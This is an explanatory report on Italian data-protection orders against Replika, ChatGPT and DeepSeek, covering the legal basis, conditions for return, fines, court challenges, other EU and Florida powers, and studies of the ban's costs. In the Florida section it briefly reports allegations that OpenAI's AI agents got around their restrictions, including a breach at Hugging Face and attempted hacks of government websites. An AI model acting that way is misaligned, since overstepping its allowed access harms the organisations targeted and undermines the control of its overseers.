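# When regulators have suspended AI systems already in use: Replika, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the comparison with aircraft groundings

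## What power lets a data protection authority stop an AI service?

Italy's data protection authority has ordered the companies behind three publicly available AI chatbots to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The orders went to Luka, the US maker of the companion app Replika, in February 2023, to OpenAI over ChatGPT in March 2023, and to the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek in January 2025. Each took effect while the authority was still investigating and applied only in Italy. The orders limited how the companies could use personal data, and a chatbot that cannot work without that data has to stop. The authority did not rule in any of the three orders that an AI model was unsafe.

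When an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft, it forbids those aircraft to fly until their makers or operators have met a stated condition, such as an inspection or a repair. Like the Italian orders, a grounding takes away a product that people already rely on, but its legal basis is the safety of the aircraft itself.

### How a law on personal data reaches a chatbot

The Italian orders rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing covers almost anything a company can do with that data, from collecting it to deleting it. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. It must also tell people what it does with their data and build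 in safeguards.

Each EU country has an independent authority to enforce these rules. Italy's is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), a four-member panel led by a president. In July 2026 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, urged parliament to fill a seat that had been empty for almost six months, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Privacy* (2026).

Article 58(2) of the GDPR lists the corrective powers of data protection authorities, which range from warnings to fines. Point (f) allows an authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The authority can issue this order before its investigation ends. Unlike a fine, which punishes past conduct, the order forbids the company to continue the processing it covers.

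The article does not mention AI, but it applies to chatbots because of how they handle users' data. Luka described how its chatbot does this in a letter of May 2023, which the Garante summarised in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (a *provvedimento* is a formal decision). When a user sends a message, the model analyses the text and generates a reply based on the latest messages in the conversation. Luka also kept a database of profile details, conversation topics and preferences. The company took users' reactions, such as "like" or "offensive", and snippets of their conversations from this database, removed names and other identifiers, and used the resulting data to refine the model.

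A companion app depends on personal information even more than most chatbots do. According to the commentary *Italian DPA Clamps Down on 'Replika', An AI Conversational Agent*, Replika uses what users tell it, such as details of their lifestyle, to adapt its personality to theirs. If Luka is barred from processing the data of users in Italy, it cannot lawfully answer them. The model stays intact, and Luka can still serve users elsewhere.

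### The Replika order of 2 February 2023

Replika generates a "virtual friend" that the user can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. The case against it started with press reports of tests in which the app had no filter for children and gave them replies wholly unsuited to their age. The Garante responded with a short order, the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*.

The Garante's own checks found that Replika required a name, an email address and a gender to open an account but did not verify age. The app did not block users even if they said they were minors. Reviewers in the two main app stores had complained of sexually inappropriate content. Both stores rated the app as suitable for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service barred only children under 13 and required those under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve mood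 and calm anxiety, and the Garante reasoned that a product that affects mood could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people.

The Garante tied these concerns to data protection through Luka's privacy policy, which failed to explain the essentials of the processing, above all what happened to children's data. Without that information, the Garante could not tell which legal basis Luka relied on, but it ruled out a contract in the case of children because minors cannot conclude a contract for this kind of service under Italian law. It concluded that the processing breached five articles of the GDPR: Article 5 (general principles), Article 6 (legal basis), Article 8 (children's consent to online services), Article 9 (sensitive data, such as data on health or sex life) and Article 25 (data protection by design). In 2025 the Garante described these more cautiously, as breaches that the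 processing "could give rise to", which better reflects what it knew at that early stage in February 2023.

The Garante then imposed a temporary limitation under Article 58(2)(f), covering the data of all users in Italy. Luka could not have applied a ban confined to minors, because it had no means of telling them from adults. The Garante's reasons for the wide scope included this missing age check and the infringements as a whole.

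The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. The company then had 20 days to report how it had complied and to offer any justification for the infringements, so it could respond only after the ban had begun. Disobeying the order carried a criminal penalty under Section 170 of Italy's data protection code, as well as an administrative fine. Under Article 83(5) of the GDPR, that fine can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Luka could challenge the order in an ordinary civil court within 30 days, or 60 if it was resident abroad.

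Stanzione signed the order alone. Article 5(8) of the Garante's Regulation 1/2000, the authority's internal rules of organisation, allows this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the panel to meet. The president may then take any measure within the panel's competence, but the panel must ratify it at its first available meeting, within 30 days. If the panel does not, the measure loses its effect from the date it was adopted. The president can therefore stop a service alone for up to a month, but needs the panel's support to stop it for longer. The panel evidently ratified the Replika order, since it treated the order as still in force in June 2023.

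### Which country's authority may act

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers chiefly to that country's data protection authority for processing that affects people in several member states. This lead authority runs the case and consults the others before it decides. Article 66 provides an exception, the urgency procedure. In exceptional circumstances, another authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may immediately adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit together. It can also ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or binding decision. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can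 act against it on its own territory under the ordinary rules.

In May 2023, Luka tried to bring itself under the one-stop-shop by telling the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, where it had employees who took part in decisions about personal data and language models. That would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority. The Garante rejected the claim for lack of evidence. Luka had not named the Dutch company or supplied any document proving that it existed, and its terms of service described Luka as a company incorporated in Delaware and operating in San Francisco.

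The Garante still had to show that Luka offered Replika to people in Italy, since the GDPR covers a company outside the EU only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. It found the proof in Luka's first reply to the order, in which the company said it had blocked access from Italy, which implied that it had had users there. The EDPB's summary, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*, lists the matter as a "national case".

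### From the ban to a conditional return

Luka closed its app and website to people in Italy without initially contesting the order. On 31 March and again on 26 April 2023, it asked the Garante to lift the limitation. Luka reported that by the end of March it had rewritten its privacy policy and put an age gate, which asks for a date of birth and turns away anyone under 18, on every registration page. It said it had also limited sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February. After a hearing on 31 May, Luka offered to give users in Italy a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, and to use the payment card as an additional check on age.

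On 22 June 2023 the panel adopted decision no. 280. It suspended the February order without revoking it, and made the suspension conditional on an order under another letter of the same article, 58(2)(d), by which an authority can tell a company to bring its processing into line with the law. The Garante required Luka to:

1. show an updated privacy policy to all users in Italy before they registered and before they entered the service;
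2. put an age gate on all registration pages;
3. add a "cooling-off period", so that a minor who had been turned away could not simply try again with a different date of birth;
4. give users in Italy an easy and effective way to exercise their data rights, including objection, access, correction and deletion;
5. submit a plan for keeping under-18s out of the service, possibly backed by software that analyses a user's language and blocks those who appear to be minors;
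6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

Luka had until 28 July 2023 to meet the first four conditions. The two plans were due fifteen days before the service reopened in Italy, and Luka had to carry them out within fifteen days of the reopening. Much of the list came from steps Luka had reported in March, namely the new policy, the age gate and the cooling-off period. The decision made these voluntary steps legally binding. The Garante had used the same method for ChatGPT two months earlier, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*.

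On 14 July Luka wrote that it had met all six conditions and that the measures would apply in Italy once it reactivated the service. Replika was therefore still unavailable there more than five months after the order. The Garante's decisions give no date for its return.

### The fine, the new inquiry and the court challenge

The investigation continued after the suspension. On 27 February 2024 the Garante notified Luka of the charges, and Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. On 10 April 2025 the panel fined Luka 5 million euros, and it announced the decision on 19 May in a press release, *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot "Replika"*.

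The panel judged Luka's conduct as it stood on 2 February 2023, the day the president issued the urgent order, so its decision is a fair test of that order. It upheld most of the order's substance, finding that Luka had identified no clear legal basis for its various uses of data, including the development of the model, that its privacy policy was incomplete and misleading, and that it had no means of checking age. Of the five articles in the order's conclusion, the panel upheld breaches of Articles 5, 6 and 25. Article 9, on sensitive data, was not among the formal charges. The panel dropped the charge under Article 8 because the investigation had shown that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so had no duty to obtain a child's valid consent.

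Luka had disputed the central fact, maintaining in a letter of May 2023 that its mobile app had an age gate even before the order and that all adult content was behind a paywall. The panel found otherwise because the sign-up process asked only for name, email and gender. Luka offered no defence to the formal charges, so nobody argued the point before the panel.

The Garante also tested the safeguards that Luka had since introduced and found them weak. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one on the profile page and keep using the app. A rejected user could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by switching to a browser's private mode and registering with a new email address, even one that did not exist. The language analysis reacted only to certain inputs, such as a clear statement that the user was under 18. The ban had led Luka to add an age check,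 but a determined teenager could get past it. The Garante did not reimpose the ban, but gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the remaining faults in the privacy policy, which was still available only in English.

In a separate, ongoing inquiry, the Garante has asked Luka what kinds of data were used to develop and train the language model behind Replika, how the company assessed the risks, and whether it anonymised or pseudonymised the data. The February 2023 order barely addressed these questions. In its 2025 decision, the panel expressly left open whether the legal bases Luka claims for running and training the model are valid.

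Luka has challenged the decision in court. In a footnote to both the decision and the press release, the Garante states that it will not apply the additional penalty of publishing the sanction order while the challenge is pending. The published decision therefore omits the passages on the fine, although the press release gives the amount. The footnote does not show that a judge has found merit in Luka's case. In OpenAI's separate appeal, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) recorded that filing the appeal was enough to suspend the additional penalty automatically. No ruling on Luka's challenge has been found, and the fine could still be annulled. In March 2026 the Rome court annulled OpenAI's 15 million euro fine, almost entirely on a procedural point, as PPC Land reported in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

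## How was ChatGPT stopped and restored in 2023, and who could stop it now?

The Garante stopped ChatGPT eight weeks after it stopped Replika, using the same powers. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy within a month, whereas Luka had to wait more than five months to restore Replika. The investigation of OpenAI continued, and in 2026 a court in Rome held that Italy had lost the right to fine the company.

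### From the data breach to the block

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports of the bug led the Garante to open an inquiry on its own initiative, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI. On 30 March Stanzione alone signed order no. 112, a temporary limitation under Article 58(2)(f), using the same urgency rule as for Replika.

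Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds for the order, which did not include the bug that prompted it. OpenAI gave no proper notice to the people whose data it collected. It had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which the Garante treated as inaccurate processing of their data. OpenAI also had no means of checking age, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, so children could receive replies unsuited to them. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had infringed Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR.

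Like the Replika order, order no. 112 took effect on receipt and gave the company 20 days to report back. It required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy but did not specify how. OpenAI chose to block access from Italy. This stopped new data coming in from users there, but the company's training material also contained data about people in Italy, and there was no obvious way to find and isolate it. An Italian lawyer pointed out within days that, on a strict reading, OpenAI might have had to shut ChatGPT down everywhere. The Garante did not insist on that reading, and ChatGPT remained available in other countries.

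On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its senior managers spoke to the whole panel by video. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order. Instead, the panel ratified it on 8 April.

### The conditions for coming back

Three days later, on 11 April, the Garante adopted decision no. 114, which would suspend the order from the day OpenAI met seven conditions. The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them.

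Two of the conditions required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining to both users and non-users how it used personal data to train its models, and to show users a privacy notice before they registered. Three more required online tools that let users and non-users in Italy object to the use of their data for training, and let anyone ask OpenAI to correct false information about them or, if correction was technically impossible, to delete their data.

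OpenAI also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to rely instead on their consent or on its "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Finally, everyone connecting from Italy had to pass an age gate.

OpenAI could leave two further measures until after the reopening. By 15 May it had to run a campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that OpenAI had probably collected their data for training and explaining how to have it deleted. By 31 May it had to submit a plan for real age verification, which had to start by 30 September and keep out children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent.

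None of this required OpenAI to change how the model behaved, whether by making it more accurate, filtering its answers or retraining it. Two of the order's four grounds did concern ChatGPT's output, namely false information about people and replies unsuited to children. The Garante dealt with the false information through a tool for correction or deletion, and with the unsuitable replies by trying to keep children out.

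OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, and the Garante announced the changes the same day. OpenAI had published the new notices and given people across Europe, including non-users, a form to object to the use of their data in training. It said it could not yet correct false information about people, but offered to delete it. Returning users in Italy had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to enter a date of birth. These checks were looser than the age gate in decision no. 114, which was meant to exclude all minors, but the Garante let the service return.

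When the Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024, one of its charges was that the company had never carried out the media campaign. OpenAI contested the charge, and no court has ruled on it. The Garante had much more leverage while ChatGPT was closed. OpenAI met the conditions for reopening in 17 days, but the campaign, which fell due after the service was back, was still in dispute three years later.

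### Was the order too hasty, and should Italy have acted alone?

Order no. 112 said that the matter could not wait for the panel to meet but did not explain why. The lawyer who had questioned the order's scope also objected to this. There was no obvious reason for the urgency, since the bug was ten days old, ChatGPT had been open to the public with the same alleged faults since 30 November 2022, and the panel could meet by video, as it did with OpenAI on 5 April. Another critic thought the Garante could have started by asking OpenAI for clarification and advising the public to be careful.

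The Garante's press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), suggests why the case was urgent. It linked the end of the urgency to OpenAI's compliance with the conditions on notices, people's rights and the legal basis for training. On this view, the case was urgent because the processing continued every day, regardless of the bug's age. The panel also confirmed the order nine days after Stanzione signed it, having already heard from OpenAI, which resolves the worry that one person had decided alone. But the confirmation did not explain the urgency, which the Garante could have done in a sentence or two on 30 March.

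The same lawyer objected that Italy had acted without coordinating with its European counterparts. If each national authority may stop a service on its own terms, a company can face up to 27 sets of conditions for one product, and people's access to it depends on where they live. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes a real risk of "parallel and fragmented proceedings" for any AI company without a recognised EU establishment.

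In March 2023, however, the Garante had no lead authority to defer to. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, so Italy would have had to wait almost eleven months for a lead authority. Its order also helped to bring about the coordination that critics had found lacking. On 13 April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could share information about possible enforcement, and OpenAI offered its new objection form well beyond Italy. The critics were right about the system's weakness, but in March 2023 Italy could only act alone or leave the service as it was.

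### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. On 26 January 2024 it notified OpenAI of the charges, and OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined the company 15 million euros. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, identified a legal basis for training before it began processing the data, informed people adequately, checked users' ages or run the required media campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign across the Italian media.

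OpenAI appealed to the court on ten grounds. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the whole amount. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision later disappeared from the authority's website. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision on OpenAI's first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

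The Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza* (2026) starts from a gap in the GDPR, which does not explicitly say what happens if a company gains an EU establishment, and with it a lead authority, while a case is pending. The EDPB's Opinion 8/2019 said that the case moves to the authority of the country where the new establishment is. The opinion is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance. The Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges and more than eight months before it imposed the fine. The judge held that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully but should then have sent the case to the Irish authority.

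The Garante had passed on its files about infringements that were still continuing but kept those about infringements it considered complete before February 2024, such as the failure to report the breach. It justified this split by citing a passage in the opinion, which says that the question of a change of establishment arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". According to ADVANT Nctm, the judge also thought the split put things in the wrong order, because an authority would have to examine the alleged infringement before it could tell whether it had the power to do so. The deciding factor is whether an authority has already taken a final decision when the lead authority changes, and the Garante had not. The judge found that none of the exceptions applied, including the urgency procedure of Article 66.

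The judgment covers only the November 2024 decision. It did not annul the March 2023 order, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that the Garante lacked the power to issue that order when OpenAI had no lead authority. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or examine the other nine grounds. He divided the costs between the parties because the questions were new.

Commentators disagree about what will happen to the allegations. ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's authority to take them up. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga are less confident, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). They point out that the court did not establish that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before February 2024, which may leave the March 2023 breach outside every authority's jurisdiction. They also say other companies could copy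 OpenAI by launching in Europe without an establishment, accepting any emergency orders, and then setting up a subsidiary in the country of their choice before any authority reaches a final decision. The first worry may be overstated, since the judge said the case should have gone to Ireland. The second follows directly from the ruling, although a company would need a genuine establishment and not just a registered name.

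As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, according to PPC Land. No appeal is known.

### Who could order a stop today?

The GDPR power that the Garante used in 2023 still exists, but for OpenAI it now lies mainly with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which can restrict or ban the company's processing across the EU. The ordinary procedure is slow because the Commission must first send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object, and the EDPB settles any remaining dispute. In urgent cases the Commission can act faster by asking the High Court, under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. It did so in August 2024 against the social network X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Within days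 X agreed in court to suspend the practice, and Grok stayed online.

Italy could still act first, but only through the urgency procedure of Article 66, which would require it to give the reasons that critics found missing in order no. 112 of March 2023. The Garante suspended that order but never revoked it. The order is probably of little use now, because if the Rome court is right about pending cases, the Garante could hardly revive it without going through Article 66. A national ban can also lead to a wider one. In July 2023 Norway's authority used Article 66 to ban Meta, whose lead authority is in Ireland, from some of its personalised advertising. In October the EDPB told Ireland to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area.

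The European Commission has acquired two further powers, neither of which depends on personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, puts it in charge of supervising very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated ChatGPT under this law on 31 August 2026. Designated services have additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. These duties begin four months after the company is notified of the designation, so they will not bind OpenAI until about the end of December 2026.

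Once the Commission has opened proceedings, Article 70 of the DSA allows it to order interim measures before finishing its investigation if it sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. These measures last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew, and a company that ignores them risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 70 is better suited to switching off a risky feature than to closing ChatGPT, because blocking a whole service is much harder. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers and then ask the national regulator where the company is established to go to court. The court can restrict access only if the infringement is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, and only for four weeks at a time.

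The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws aimed at the model itself. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to comply with its duties under the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are requests, but a company that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and no request to withdraw a model is known. New privacy notices and an age gate would not be enough to restore a model that OpenAI had to withdraw under Article 93.

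### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to restrict OpenAI through the courts. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in the state court for Highlands County, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and that it released ChatGPT without proper safeguards. The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge there ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction and sent it back to state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September.

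On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the lawsuit continues. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) corrected some early coverage that had called it an emergency injunction. The request goes well beyond what the Garante ordered. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He also wants it to bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and from misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. Other parts of the request concern the chatbot's behaviour, such as its use of the first person and its tendency to prolong conversations.

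The evidence also differs from Italy's. Uthmeier cites cases in which OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around their restrictions. These include a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. He also argues in the motion that OpenAI has publicly endorsed restraints of this kind. OpenAI answered that it wants to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Walker and Lotz note that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

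Uthmeier must persuade a judge before any restriction begins, whereas the Garante's order bound OpenAI on receipt and OpenAI could challenge it only afterwards. Even if Florida succeeds, adults there might keep ChatGPT. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, calls a statewide shutdown an extreme scenario and thinks OpenAI would more likely change the service in Florida or withdraw parts of it. OpenAI could also argue that federal law overrides the state's demands. No ruling on the request is known.

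## Did the orders keep people from using the services, and what did the interruption cost?

OpenAI blocked connections to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses on 31 March 2023. The order applied to OpenAI, not its users, so people in Italy could still use ChatGPT by making their connection appear to come from another country. They would usually do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server elsewhere.

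### How many people got around the ChatGPT block?

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Google searches for VPNs in Italy with those in other EU countries. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches were 52 points above their estimate for Italy without a ban, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap then narrowed, and averaged 21 points over the working week. The scale measures relative interest, not numbers of people, and someone who looks up a VPN may never install one.

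Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of people in Italy using ordinary Tor connections barely changed, but the number connecting through Tor "bridges", which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by about 9%. They suggest that people chose bridges to avoid being refused by ChatGPT. But a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own network, not from the website they visit, so it would not have helped anyone get past OpenAI's block. The search figures are better evidence, though they show only that many people looked for a way around the block.

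The best sign that the block reduced use comes from financial analysts' reports. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, checked these reports with measures designed to detect AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, which may explain why the block reduced use in offices even though it was easy to evade at home.

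People could also switch to another tool. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, as did Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were not yet available there. A later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), says both were still accessible, but *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. *Beyond Code* goes too far, though, in concluding that developers had no other general-purpose chatbot, since Bing was available.

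### What the ban cost software developers

All three papers on programmers use data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code and where every public contribution is dated. The papers reach very different results, although each compares the change in activity in Italy after the ban with the change over the same period in countries that kept ChatGPT.

The first study, from April 2023, covered about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an organisation on their profile, the share who published a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Users with no listed organisation showed no change, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change in either group.

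The 50% drop is small in absolute terms. About 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points. The sample had just under a thousand Italian users with an organisation, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. The margin of error is also wide, ranging from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine tenths.

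Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper in June 2024 with a larger one, which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They measured whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on each of the four working days from 3 to 6 April, and compared the results with the same days of the previous week. The ban made no significant difference overall. Experienced users, those with accounts from before 2017, were about as active as before, although they resolved fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced users' chance of being active on a given day rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed.

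Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the effect to the faulty code that ChatGPT often produced in early 2023. They argue that beginners lost more time to its mistakes than they saved by using it, and cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also admit that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. The effect was strongest two days into the ban and then shrank.

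Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and matched Italian users with similar users abroad. They measured output by adding up the projects each person started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. Output in Italy was 6.4% lower during the ban than it would otherwise have been. Among the newest quarter of users it was 15.2% lower, and it had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

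Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the periods studied. They argue that designing, coding and testing software takes weeks, so a four-day study would miss most of the effect. Their own results are evidence against this. For the first week of the ban alone, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, they found a larger fall, of 8.7%. The effect was also uneven over the full four weeks, at about 8% in the first week, close to nothing in the third and 7% in the fourth.

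The choice of measure probably explains more of the disagreement. A developer who makes three changes in a week instead of five has done less work by Bonabi and colleagues' count, but may look just as active in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, which mainly recorded whether a person did anything that day. This can't be the full explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they counted the amount of activity. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, one as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter. None of these differences easily explains why one study found a gain for beginners and the other a loss of 15%.

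Developers could have limited their loss of output by switching to Copilot. To test whether they did, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects written in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They consider the two results similar and conclude that few developers switched. The smaller drop in the first group is what one would expect if some had switched, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether they did.

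The most credible estimate of the overall loss is a fall of several percent in the volume of public code, since it comes from the largest sample and the longest period. The first paper's estimate that output halved should not be used, and the effect on beginners is unsettled. Much of the work on public GitHub projects is voluntary, so a percentage loss there does not imply the same loss for Italian software companies.

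### Analysts and investors

The financial analysts in Bertomeu and colleagues' study offer a cleaner comparison, because analysts in Italy and abroad often follow the same company. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firm. The difference was larger for those whose earlier reports had looked more like AI-assisted writing, which makes a coincidence less likely. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, a sign that investors were less well informed.

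An earlier version of this research, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reports a much larger loss. It sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist. Compared with similar European companies, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their market value over the ban relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms lost more. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

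It seems unlikely that four weeks without a chatbot destroyed 9% of a company's value, especially when many people expected ChatGPT to return. Share prices did not noticeably rebound in the two months after it did. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in these firms' long-term prospects, perhaps because they feared more regulation. If so, the 9% reflects what investors expected Italy to do next rather than the cost of the interruption. Something else may instead have been hurting the same firms. The figure does not appear in the abstract of the 2025 article, which focuses on analysts and market information.

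These studies all measure the ban's downsides, and none estimates its benefits, such as how many children it kept away from ChatGPT or how much personal data it kept from OpenAI. No comparable study of the Replika order is known.

### DeepSeek: an order the company did not accept

DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in January 2025. Altroconsumo, a large Italian consumer organisation, complained to the Garante about the service at the end of that month, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the app what personal data they collected, where they got it, on what legal basis they used it and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to reply.

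The companies behind DeepSeek replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante's four members banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy. Unlike the Replika and ChatGPT orders, this one was the full panel's decision from the start.

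Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records what officials found when they checked DeepSeek that day. The app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still opened and existing users could log in. New registrations were restricted because of cyberattacks on DeepSeek, not Italian law. ThePrint reported, based on checks made the day before, that the app also still worked for Italians who had downloaded it earlier. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied.

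The Garante then listed the breaches. The companies had not cooperated with its inquiry or appointed a representative in the EU. Their privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. They stored users' data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the GDPR's security rules.

The order imposed a "definitive" limitation, which, unlike a temporary one, has no built-in end. The word suggests a final decision, yet the limitation was imposed "pending the completion of the necessary investigation". The Garante also reserved the right to take further measures after the inquiry, which could mean a fine or new conditions.

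The Garante declared the processing unlawful two days after sending its first questions, based on a brief reply and a published privacy policy. This was enough for some of the charges, since anyone could see that the policy was only in English. The charge about storage in China needed more evidence, but the Garante inferred a security breach from the data's location alone, without examining how the companies protected it. The Garante probably chose a definitive ban because a temporary one opens a negotiation, and DeepSeek had denied that there was anything to negotiate.

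### Why the DeepSeek website stayed open

The Garante announced that it had "blocked" DeepSeek, but it had only ordered the companies to stop. They did not close the website, and the Garante could not close it itself. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the Garante then wrote to an association of Italian internet providers to point out the violation. The association did not include the large operators TIM, WindTre and Fastweb. The Garante did not ask the providers to block the site, because it had no legal power to do so. Italian law requires providers to block illegal gambling sites and pirated football broadcasts, but it had no equivalent rule for breaches of data protection law. The association said it was open to talks but did not block the site.

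According to Longo, the Garante also hoped for help from the communications authority, AGCom, and considered asking parliament for a new law. Later in 2025, AGCom argued that the DeepSeek chatbot works like a search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act. It reserved the right to act but is not known to have ordered a block.

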